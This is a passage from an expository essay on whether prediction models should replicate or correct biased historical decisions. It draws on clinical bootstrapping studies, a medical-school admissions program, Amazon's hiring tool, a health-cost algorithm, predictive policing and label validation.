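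Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas based on their own judgments. Each psychologist saw 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics and, without meeting the patients, rated how likely each one was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses, which he had not used to build the formulas.

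The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The formulas averaged 0.31. The gain was small but widespread, with 25 of the 29 formulas doing better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still did better than the psychologist they copied.

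An equation from earlier research shows where the gain comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. C measures whether the judge has any useful insight that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

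For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist applies the same weights inconsistently, which reduces accuracy to 0.24, and extra insight adds back about 0.05. (The total is 0.29 rather than 0.28 because the inputs are rounded averages.) The formula is more accurate because inconsistency lowered the psychologists' accuracy slightly more than their extra insight raised it.

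Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in a 1971 study of admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Members of the department had rated their graduate students' performance on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's original scores correlated with those later ratings at 0.19, and a formula fitted to the committee's scores correlated with them at 0.25. The evidence is weak because the committee had changed its scoring scale over the years and Dawes could compare its scores with later performance for only 23 of 111 students.

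A formula that replicates a judge's decisions can average out the effects of mood, but it preserves a consistent prejudice. Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013) quotes Dawes's own condition for the method, that a judge's departures from sound principles must be "not systematically related to the variables the decision maker is considering". Suppose a manager takes 5 points off every applicant from group B, and fatigue and mood raise or lower each score by up to 10 more. Over hundreds of files, the effects of fatigue and mood cancel out, but the 5-point penalty remains. Goldberg's paper includes a similar warning from two other psychologists, Cronbach and Gleser, that a formula will keep any misconception the judges share.

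Consistency can even leave the people a manager disfavours worse off. This happened in the invented firm, where the yes-or-no model treated identical files identically and rejected everyone in group B.

There is also a simpler way to be consistent. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asks whether the formulas succeed because they capture the experts' policy or only because they are formulas. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had tested this by building 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five prediction tasks. They fixed only the direction of each factor, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

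| What was predicted | Human judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
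| Values of ellipses, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models that copied the experts beat them every time, but models with random weights did about as well as the copies, and models with equal weights did better than both in all five tasks. The experts helped by identifying which factors mattered and in which direction. The weights they gave those factors, which can conceal prejudice, added little or nothing.

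Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Forty-three loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt with 74% accuracy, compared with 72% for formulas that copied them. Goldberg later rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and found that 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they copied. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities was more accurate than both the officers and the formulas, classifying 80% of the firms correctly on its own.

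A firm that wants consistency can therefore ask its managers to list what matters, leave group membership off the list, and add up the scores. This is close to the rubric that worked well in the admissions experiment. It would not remove a prejudice that affects the list, such as treating career breaks as a fault.

### When copying prejudice pays

Firms may also have a financial reason to copy prejudiced records. In *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, the economist David Jin compares two algorithms that use such records to choose among applicants from a disadvantaged group. He proves that, above a certain level of past prejudice, a firm earns more from the algorithm that passes the prejudice on.

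An earlier manager has seen two things about each applicant: a signal θ that goes into the records, such as education or experience, and one that does not, such as the impression the applicant made at interview. From both, the manager estimates the chance κ that the applicant is qualified, and hires the applicant if

κ × (gain from a good hire) − (1 − κ) × (loss from a bad hire) > τ

Here τ is the manager's prejudice against the group. If τ is zero, the manager hires anyone who seems likely to be worth hiring. If it is positive, the manager holds applicants from the group to a higher standard, and if it is negative, the manager favours them.

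The firm then receives the records. They show θ and the manager's decision for every applicant, and whether the applicant proved to be qualified for those the manager hired. The firm can train either of two algorithms:

- s₁ predicts whether an applicant is *qualified*, using only the people the manager hired.
- s₂ predicts whether the manager would have *hired* the applicant, using everyone.

The firm treats whichever score it picks as the applicant's chance of being qualified, and hires if the expected profit is positive. As the manager's prejudice grows, the group's scores fall under s₂ and rise under s₁, which is the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described.

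A small example shows how this affects profits. As in Jin's simulations, a good hire earns the firm 5, a bad hire costs it 6, and half the applicants are qualified. The other numbers are invented. Of 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group, 50 have good grades, and 35 of those are qualified. The other 50 have poor grades, and 15 of those are qualified. The firm breaks even on an applicant with about a 55% chance of being qualified, so it does best to hire only the applicants with good grades, which earns 35 × 5 − 15 × 6, or 85. Hiring all 100 would lose 50.

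| Earlier manager | Hired with good grades (qualified) | Hired with poor grades (qualified) | Firm's profit with s₁ | Firm's profit with s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the group | 50 (35) | 40 (14) | 85 | −50 |
| Prejudiced | 30 (27) | 8 (6) | −50 | 85 |
| Very prejudiced | 20 (19) | 5 (4) | −50 | 0 |

In the middle row, the manager hired only people who interviewed well, so 90% of the hires with good grades and 75% of the hires with poor grades turned out to be qualified. Both figures are above 55%, so a firm using s₁ hires everyone. With s₂ the scores are 60% and 16%, because the manager hired 30 of the 50 applicants with good grades and 8 of the 50 with poor grades. The firm hires only those with good grades, which happens to be the best policy. In the bottom row, both s₂ scores are below 55%, so the firm hires nobody.

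Jin proves that the two algorithms are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice, with s₁ earning more below that level and s₂ earning more above it. The proof assumes that hiring everyone would lose money and that stronger signals, recorded or not, make an applicant more likely to be qualified. It also requires that both scores rise with θ and that, when prejudice is high, the applicants whom s₁ accepts and s₂ rejects are not too likely to be qualified. Jin argues that this last condition is natural and reports that it held in his simulations with common continuous distributions, but he does not prove it.

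The theorem is a much weaker argument for replication than it first appears, because s₁ is a weak benchmark. A manager, prejudiced or not, hires only people who seem worth hiring. If the manager and the firm assign the same values to good and bad hires, the people hired at every level of θ will on average be above the firm's break-even point. A firm using s₁ will therefore hire every applicant, and a firm using s₂ can do better by hiring no one.

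The comparison also depends on how the firm uses the scores. Both scores rise with θ, so they rank the applicants in the same order. If the firm had 50 places and filled them from the top of the list, it would hire the same 50 people with either algorithm and earn 85 in every row of the table. Profits differ in the table only because the firm treats a misleading score as a true probability.

Jin doesn't compare either algorithm with a corrected one, so the theorem cannot show that replication is more profitable than correction. The theorem covers only applicants from the disadvantaged group to a single firm without competitors. In the bottom row, where copying the prejudice is more profitable, the firm avoids a loss by turning away 50 qualified people.

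### Who decides what the data should have said

Anyone who corrects a dataset has to decide what it ought to contain. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) gives the example of researchers who removed gender stereotypes from the numbers a language system uses to represent words. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" and kept the one between "queen" and "female". Few people would object to either choice, but a developer also has to decide about words such as "midwife" and "ballerina", and users may never learn what the developer chose.

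Experts can also disagree about whether there is a bias to correct. Demartini and his co-authors cite a study in which several groups of analysts used the same data on football matches to judge whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The groups came to different conclusions. If they had then corrected the data, they would presumably have produced different datasets.

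The three researchers conclude that developers should *manage* bias and not simply remove it. They propose five steps:

1. *Identify* whether the data or the system may be biased, by asking where the data came from and who labelled them.
2. *Measure* the bias, for instance by comparing how often different annotators use each label.
3. *Index* it, by storing information with each item about who labelled it, what their background was and how someone could adjust for the bias.
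4. *Surface* it, by showing it to users. A search engine could tell someone looking for pictures of nurses that 870 of the top 1,000 results show women, and that women make up 89% of the profession according to official figures.
5. *Adapt* to it, by giving users tools to change the results if they wish, for example to see equal numbers of men and women.

This scheme preserves the original records and lets users undo adjustments they disagree with, which is an advantage over a developer's silent edits. The researchers also point out that the right adjustment can vary by place. Women are a majority of science and engineering students at many universities in Iran and India, so a correction designed for another country might not suit users there.

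The scheme works well when the person who chooses also lives with the result, as someone searching for pictures does. In hiring, the manager is the user, but the result affects the applicant. A prejudiced manager can choose not to adjust for bias, and the applicant has no say. Demartini and his co-authors list job applications among the tasks that may benefit from fairness, but their scheme leaves the decision with the user.

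Leaving the records alone is also not a neutral choice. A firm that refuses to let an analyst relabel 120 rejected applicants is choosing its former managers' opinion of them over the analyst's. It needs evidence for that choice, just as the analyst would need evidence for relabeling them.

The argument is therefore more useful as guidance on how to correct data than as a case against correcting it. A developer can keep the original labels, record every change and explain the reasons. Nobody knows how well the full scheme would work, because the researchers have proposed it without testing a working system. They also concede that telling users about bias could do harm, because some people may not want to be confronted with evidence of discrimination.

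### Correcting the decision and leaving the records alone

An organisation can have both a faithful model and a fair outcome if it separates the prediction from the decision. It can train the model on uncorrected records to get the most accurate forecast possible, then change the rule that turns the forecast into an action. Medical appointments are a well-studied example.

Many patients miss their appointments, which leaves doctors idle, so clinics book two patients into the same slot, hoping that one won't come. To choose the pair, newer systems use a model to predict each patient's chance of turning up. A second program then looks for the schedule with the lowest combined total of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. That schedule usually puts the patients least likely to come into the double-booked slot or the one after it, where waits are longest if everyone comes.

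In the United States this affects Black patients more than others. A survey of 44 clinics, cited in *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines*, found that patients missed 23% of appointments overall and that the rate was 1.8 times higher for African Americans. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, attribute much of the difference to poverty. The records are accurate, so this is historical bias, and relabeling missed appointments as kept would make the forecasts worse.

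Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the problem with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. Patients *c*, *d* and *e* are Black, and *a* and *b* are not. The system books *a* first, then *d* and *e* together, then *c*, and *b* last. Patient *a* never waits, and *b* waits only if *c*, *d* and *e* all come.

If *a* and *b* each have a 90% chance of coming and the others 60%, a Black patient who comes will wait 9.6 minutes on average, and a non-Black patient 3.2 minutes. If the clinic swaps *a* and *c*, the waits change even though the forecasts stay the same.

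| Order of appointments | Average wait, Black patients | Average wait, non-Black patients | Expected overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *d* and *e*, then *c*, then *b* | 9.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| *c*, then *d* and *e*, then *a*, then *b* | 6.0 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Each of these on alternate days | 7.8 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, applied the same idea to a real clinic. They changed the scheduling program to minimise the waiting time of the racial group with the longest expected wait, rather than the waiting time of all patients. This pushes the groups towards equal waits, because a schedule that helps one group too much makes the other wait longest. In the table, alternating the two orders does best by this standard.

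The researchers used data from a large East Coast clinic, covering about 40,000 appointments according to the trade site Healthcare IT News. Under standard scheduling, Black patients waited about 30% longer than others. Shanklin and colleagues report how four alternatives performed.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency compared with standard scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scheduling | about 30% | none |
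| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data such as postcode and employment | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not statistically significant | 1% |

Withholding socio-economic data from the model made its forecasts less accurate and still left a gap, because patients' records of missed appointments also correlate with race. Changing the scheduling rule removed the measurable gap at a quarter of the cost, but it required the clinic to use patients' race openly, which some clinics may be reluctant to do. The version that ignores race was less successful. Shanklin and colleagues describe it as a partial solution, while Samorani and colleagues say that such methods fail to achieve both efficiency and fairness.

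These figures come from one clinic and from overlapping teams of researchers who also designed the remedy. They may also leave out a later benefit. Samorani's earlier account, *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, suggests that long waits may discourage patients and cause more missed appointments. If so, a fairer schedule could gradually improve attendance.

The method suits appointments because the label is reliable, since the clinic knows whether each patient it booked came. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend changing the decision when a model's predictions are accurate, and changing the model when they are not.

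Hiring records are often the less trustworthy kind, but correcting the decision can sometimes work there too. The invented firm's replicating model scores qualified applicants from group B at 40% and unqualified ones at zero. If the firm lowers its cutoff for group B from 50% to 40%, it will accept all 200 qualified people without changing any labels. It would still need a reason to believe that the managers had been unfair to group B, as it would before relabelling or reweighting the data.

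If the managers had instead rejected everyone in group B who had taken a career break, the model would give qualified applicants of this kind a score of zero, the same as unqualified applicants. No cutoff could then separate the two, so the firm would have to re-examine the labels or reassess the applicants.

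## What happened when existing practice was replicated

Supporters of replication expect a copy of an operation to be useful to the people who run it. St George's Hospital Medical School in London, whose selectors were biased against women and people with an immigrant background, tested this unusually directly. Its staff set out to copy their own selection decisions and measured how closely the results matched. Other organizations copied existing practice less deliberately. Amazon built a hiring tool from old résumés, American hospitals used past spending to find patients who needed extra care, and police forces used old crime records to direct new patrols.

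### A medical school that copied its selectors

In the 1970s, St George's rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone. About 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so the first reading of the form decided the outcome for most applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, thought a computer could do this reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors.

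*A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), describes the program's development and use. Franglen analysed how staff made their choices, wrote rules to match, and kept changing them until, in 1979, the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection. Franglen wrote the rules by hand, whereas a modern model would learn them from data, but he judged the result as many developers do now, by its agreement with people's decisions.

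The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, an official inquiry later found that the program could deduct 15 points from applicants with non-European names and deducted an average of three points from women.

Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes seeing the penalties at work. In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office where an administrator was entering applications. He asked the administrator to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When they changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would have got an interview and the second a rejection. Collier wrote this account 34 years later, but the 18-point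 difference is exactly the sum of the two penalties.

Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about 500 people a year. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received offers, though applicants near the cutoff may have done somewhat worse than average.

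Franglen's test could not have revealed this. Suppose a program without the penalties would have invited those 60 people in place of 60 others. Its decisions would have differed from the biased ones in 120 of 2,000 cases, so the two would have agreed 94% of the time. IEEE Spectrum describes the 90–95% as the share of cases in which program and panel agreed. The editorial calls it a correlation, which is a different measure, and may be more exact. But if IEEE Spectrum's description is right, a fair program could have passed the same test. The administrators took the figure as proof that the program could replace the selectors, but it didn't show that the program contained the penalties or needed them to match the selectors.

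Lowry and Macpherson thought the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. They noted that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, where no one has suggested that a program was to blame. This made them worry about what selectors at other schools were doing. A defender of replication can fairly say that the program was no worse than the people it replaced, but that is a low standard. The program also gave the selectors' prejudice a fixed value in points, which the school then applied for four years.

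There is some evidence that the prejudice led the school to turn away good applicants. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students had entered through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Clearing is the process by which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. Younge attributes the difference to non-Caucasian candidates whom the program had marked down but who went on to get the grades and came in by this second route. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they don't prove that the program had turned down these particular students. They also explain why the bias was hard to see, since anyone who looked around a lecture theatre at St George's would have thought that the school had no problem.

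Accounts differ on who knew that the program contained a racial element. The school said it had no idea, and that nobody had raised the point when staff reviewed the program. Collier cites a confidential memo showing that a junior administrator, William Evans, had complained of discrimination in 1984 and that his manager had told him to keep it confidential. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review that did notice the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen in effect defended replication, correctly telling the reviewers that the rules came from earlier admissions data but wrongly assuring them that the rules would make only a marginal difference.

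Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). The commission chose not to serve the formal notice the law allowed. St George's scrapped the program, tried to trace people it might have wronged, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

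Copying the selectors' decisions into a program had one unplanned benefit, which was that it made their bias easier to show. Selectors at other medical schools could always say that they had judged each applicant as a whole, but at St George's the penalties were written into the program. Collier could demonstrate them just by changing two entries on a screen, much as researchers now test models by swapping the names on a résumé.

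### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the best-known example of a model that learned prejudice from past hiring, but there is less public evidence for that description than the tool's fame suggests. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

They said that a team in Edinburgh had been working since 2014 on software to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's",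 as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

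The cause of the bias has to be inferred. Dastin attributes it to the predominance of men among the résumés, but a shortage of women would not produce it by itself, so something else must have contributed. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each, or 90 men and 10 women. The word "women's" then does not help predict whether an applicant was hired, and a model trained on these decisions would not learn to penalise it.

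Recruiters may have hired women less often than equally good men, which is the usual explanation. The developers may also have trained the models to look for résumés resembling those of past applicants or employees. Any word that was rare in those résumés could then have counted against a candidate, even if every hiring decision had been fair. Dastin's sources describe patterns in résumés but do not say what label the models were predicting. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* raises a third possibility, that the data left out job-related features that differed between men and women.

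The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources said that Amazon shut the project down when its results were almost random. That makes the case weak evidence about replication, because a faithful copy of Amazon's recruiters would at least have recommended the kind of people Amazon hired. It is better evidence about correcting bias by removing known terms, because Amazon did this and its own staff did not trust the result.

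### A health score that predicted spending

The evidence in the health-care case is much better because the researchers had data on the model's inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex medical needs. Many choose the patients using commercial software that predicts how much each person's care will cost over the next year. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

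*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored in the top 3%, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

The software reproduced past spending patterns well. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same. Among the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the predictions against the cost label would have found almost nothing wrong. The Society of Actuaries had also compared the ten most popular products by how accurately they predicted costs.

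But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The software did not use race as an input. The difference arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other possible causes, such as distrust of doctors, the way doctors treat Black patients, and problems with transport, work or child care that make appointments hard to keep.

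To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a different selection. They swapped a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, so no hospital could achieve this increase by retraining the software. People often wrongly quote these figures as the result of fixing it.

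In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the label. The table gives the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs that the top group accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
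| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the top row and the bottom one. The model in the bottom row was worse at finding expensive patients, so an insurer that cares only about total spending would have a reason to keep the old label. That reason is weaker for these programmes because they save money mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as visits to family doctors. The top group selected by the model trained on avoidable costs (the middle row) accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs. A hospital that chose avoidable costs, the label closer to its financial aim, would also have selected more Black patients.

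Doctors could have corrected the scores, because they decided which of the referred patients to enrol, but they made little difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted illness, which reduced one measure of the bias by more than 80%. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes a letter of 25 October 2019 in which New York's financial and health authorities told UnitedHealth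 Group to show that its Impact Pro software was not discriminatory or to stop using it.

Later research has tried to make such faults easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examined the same three labels using a measure designed to detect distorted labels, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to choose the least biased label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed the case to see how the choice of risk factors matters when cost is the label. A hospital that has no good record of illness can sometimes do better by giving less information to a model that predicts cost.

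The original software would still have suited a finance department drawing up next year's budget. The harm came from using its spending forecast to decide who needed care.

### Patrols that follow their own records

In the cases so far, the model's decisions did not change the data it had learned from, but in predictive policing they can. Software uses records of past crime to predict where crime will occur, the police patrol those places, and what they find goes into the records used for the next prediction.

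An invented city has two districts, North and South, and ten police patrols. Crime is equally common in both districts, and each patrol records two offences a week wherever it goes. In the past the police sent six patrols to North and four to South, so their files contain 60 offences from North and 40 from South. Now the police start using these files to decide where to send patrols.

1. The software compares the districts and rates North as the more dangerous, because it has more recorded offences.
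2. The police send all ten patrols to North.
3. The patrols record 20 offences there. Nobody patrols South, so nobody records any offences in South.
4. The new offences go into the files, which now show 80 for North and 40 for South, and the software makes its next prediction.

| Weeks | North's share of recorded crime if every patrol goes to the district with more | North's share if the police divide patrols in proportion to the records |
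|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 92% | 60% |

South has half of the crime throughout. Under the first rule, the records become steadily less accurate, yet they seem to confirm each prediction because the police do find crime where the software sends them. Under the second rule, the old skew persists without growing. As with the invented firm's hiring model, much of the amplification comes from turning a difference of degree into an all-or-nothing decision.

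Dividing patrols in proportion to recorded crime is not safe when the districts really differ. Suppose North has twice as much crime as South, so a patrol records four offences a week in North and two in South, and each district starts with 50 offences on file. An accurate share for North would be 67% of the records. Its share passes that figure within two months and reaches about 90% after three years, because North gets more patrols and each patrol there also finds more crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) proves a general version of this result. In its model, the police choose a district at random each day, in proportion to the crime on record, and add what they discover to the file. The district with more crime ends up with practically all the patrols, however small the real difference was.

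In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent patrols mostly to poorer, non-white neighbourhoods where the police had already made many drug arrests. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm's predictions became even more concentrated there.

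The loop depends on counting offences without counting the effort spent finding them. In the city with equal crime, the police could divide each district's offences by its number of patrols, which would give both districts the same rate. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which gives a discovered offence less weight the more likely the police were to be in that district. Such a correction needs some patrols in every district, because nobody can calculate a rate for a place the police never visit. The police can also use crimes that residents report as a check, but Ensign's team found that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. Residents' reports can also be skewed, as the Dutch tips about benefit fraud may have been.

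Both papers rely on models and simulations, so they show what such software could do rather than what it did in any city. The best-known field test found no such harm. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where officers received patrol maps from the algorithm on some days and from human crime analysts on others. The proportions of arrests by racial group did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, which is a reason for some caution. The software also predicted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves, so those records depend much less on where officers go than drug arrests do. And because the comparison was with human analysts, the trial suggests only that the algorithm was no more biased than they were, as one would expect if it replicated their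 practice well.

### The systems nobody hears about

Apart from the Los Angeles trial, these cases became known because someone found a fault, so they are a poor guide to how often replication goes wrong. This is the problem of selective labels again, applied to whole systems instead of loan applicants. Suppose that 1,000 organisations copy their past practice and 50 of the copies do harm. If outsiders discover one harmful system in ten, and nobody writes about the others, the public will hear of five cases, all of them failures. It would also hear of five failures if 500 of the copies did harm and outsiders discovered one in a hundred.

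In hiring, much of the copying of past decisions may go unseen. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 Harvard Business School survey in which 63% of employers used a recruitment management system, software that commonly filters and ranks candidates. It also cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring algorithms, which found that vendors often claimed to have reduced bias but gave no evidence and seldom published useful technical details. An outsider can't tell from such claims whether a product copies an employer's past decisions or improves on them.

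Testing a model from outside answers a narrower question. Rao and colleagues had two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, score transcripts of 100 British and 100 Indian practice interviews. The Indian transcripts scored lower on every measure, including how employable the person seemed, although the researchers had removed names and places. Differences in vocabulary and sentence length explained only part of the gap. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different sex, caste or region made no significant difference.

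The gap may have causes other than prejudice. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while the British participants were native speakers of English, half of them 30 or older, and some of them may have given better interviews. The test also used no employer's past decisions, so it provides little evidence about replication. But like the redacted admissions files, it suggests that a model can pass a test with swapped names and still score two groups differently because of how their members write or speak.

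To show that copying its existing practice had worked, an employer would need a measure of success that did not come from the people whose decisions the model copied. For instance, it could let the model and the managers each choose some of the new staff, then have someone who did not know how each person was chosen assess their work a year later. An employer whose model did well would have little reason to publish the result and might prefer to keep the advantage to itself.

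A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a program is fair. For four years, the program at St George's seemed to work well. It saved staff time, its decisions closely matched the old panel's, and a senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong. The school also had more students from ethnic minorities than most of its rivals. Rejected applicants could not have known about the 15 points. Evans did know, but nothing changed when he complained. After Collier went to the commission, colleagues ostracised him and told him he would never become a professor. He became one some years later and eventually received a public apology.

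## What human checking of training data can and cannot do

Geoffrey Franglen tested the St George's program thoroughly, but only against the gradings of the panel it copied. A firm that pays people to check its training data can easily make the same mistake, because "check the labels" can mean several different jobs, and doing one of them perfectly may contribute nothing to the others.

### Three kinds of check

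Suppose a validator at the invented firm opens the file of one of the 120 qualified group B applicants whom the managers turned down. This applicant's label in the training data is "rejected".

In a *record check*, the validator compares the label with the original document. The managers did reject this applicant, so the label passes.

In a *rubric check*, the validator compares the label with a stated standard. If the firm's rubric is to accept everyone who is qualified, a label that rejects a qualified applicant fails the check.

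In a *standards review*, someone asks whether the rubric itself is right. The rubric might require a written test that has little to do with the job, or leave out something that matters, such as experience in a similar post. Comparing labels with the rubric would not reveal either fault.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook kept the rubric check separate from the standards review. Its example is a platform's rule against bullying, which human labellers apply to posts. The labellers may apply the rule wrongly, or more harshly to one group than to another. The rule may also be too narrow to cover the bullying that some groups experience, even when labellers apply it correctly. More careful labelling would not fix that, so the problem has to go to the people who write the rules.

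Replication mainly requires a record check. A model meant to forecast the managers' offers has to learn from all 120 rejections, and a validator who "fixes" them will make the forecast less accurate. Correction requires a rubric check, because a record check would pass all 120. The firm needs a standards review to choose between replication and correction, because it can't call the rejections mistakes until it has decided what they should have depended on.

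Organisations seldom ask label-checkers about the standard. According to *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), those who commission online labelling often choose workers by quality metrics rather than by knowledge or experience, and the platforms are often designed to treat workers as interchangeable. Treating them this way is reasonable for a record check, which any careful reader can do, but less reasonable when the workers' own judgement decides which posts count as hate speech. *Discipline and Label* (2024) argues that ground truth in computer science does not exist independently of the minds of developers and labellers, so what matters is who gets to decide it. This goes too far for some labels, because whether a borrower repaid a loan does not depend on who records it, but it fits a label such as "suitable for the job" much better.

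### Why agreement is not accuracy

A common way to improve labels is to have several people label each case and take the majority answer. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three validators label every file, and each gets 20% of the files wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least two validators are wrong. The chance that a given pair is wrong and the third validator is right is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. There are three possible pairs, so exactly two validators are wrong on 9.6% of files. All three are wrong on another 0.8%. The majority is wrong on 10.4% of files in total, about half as often as a single validator. With five validators the figure falls to 5.8%, and with eleven to 1.2%.

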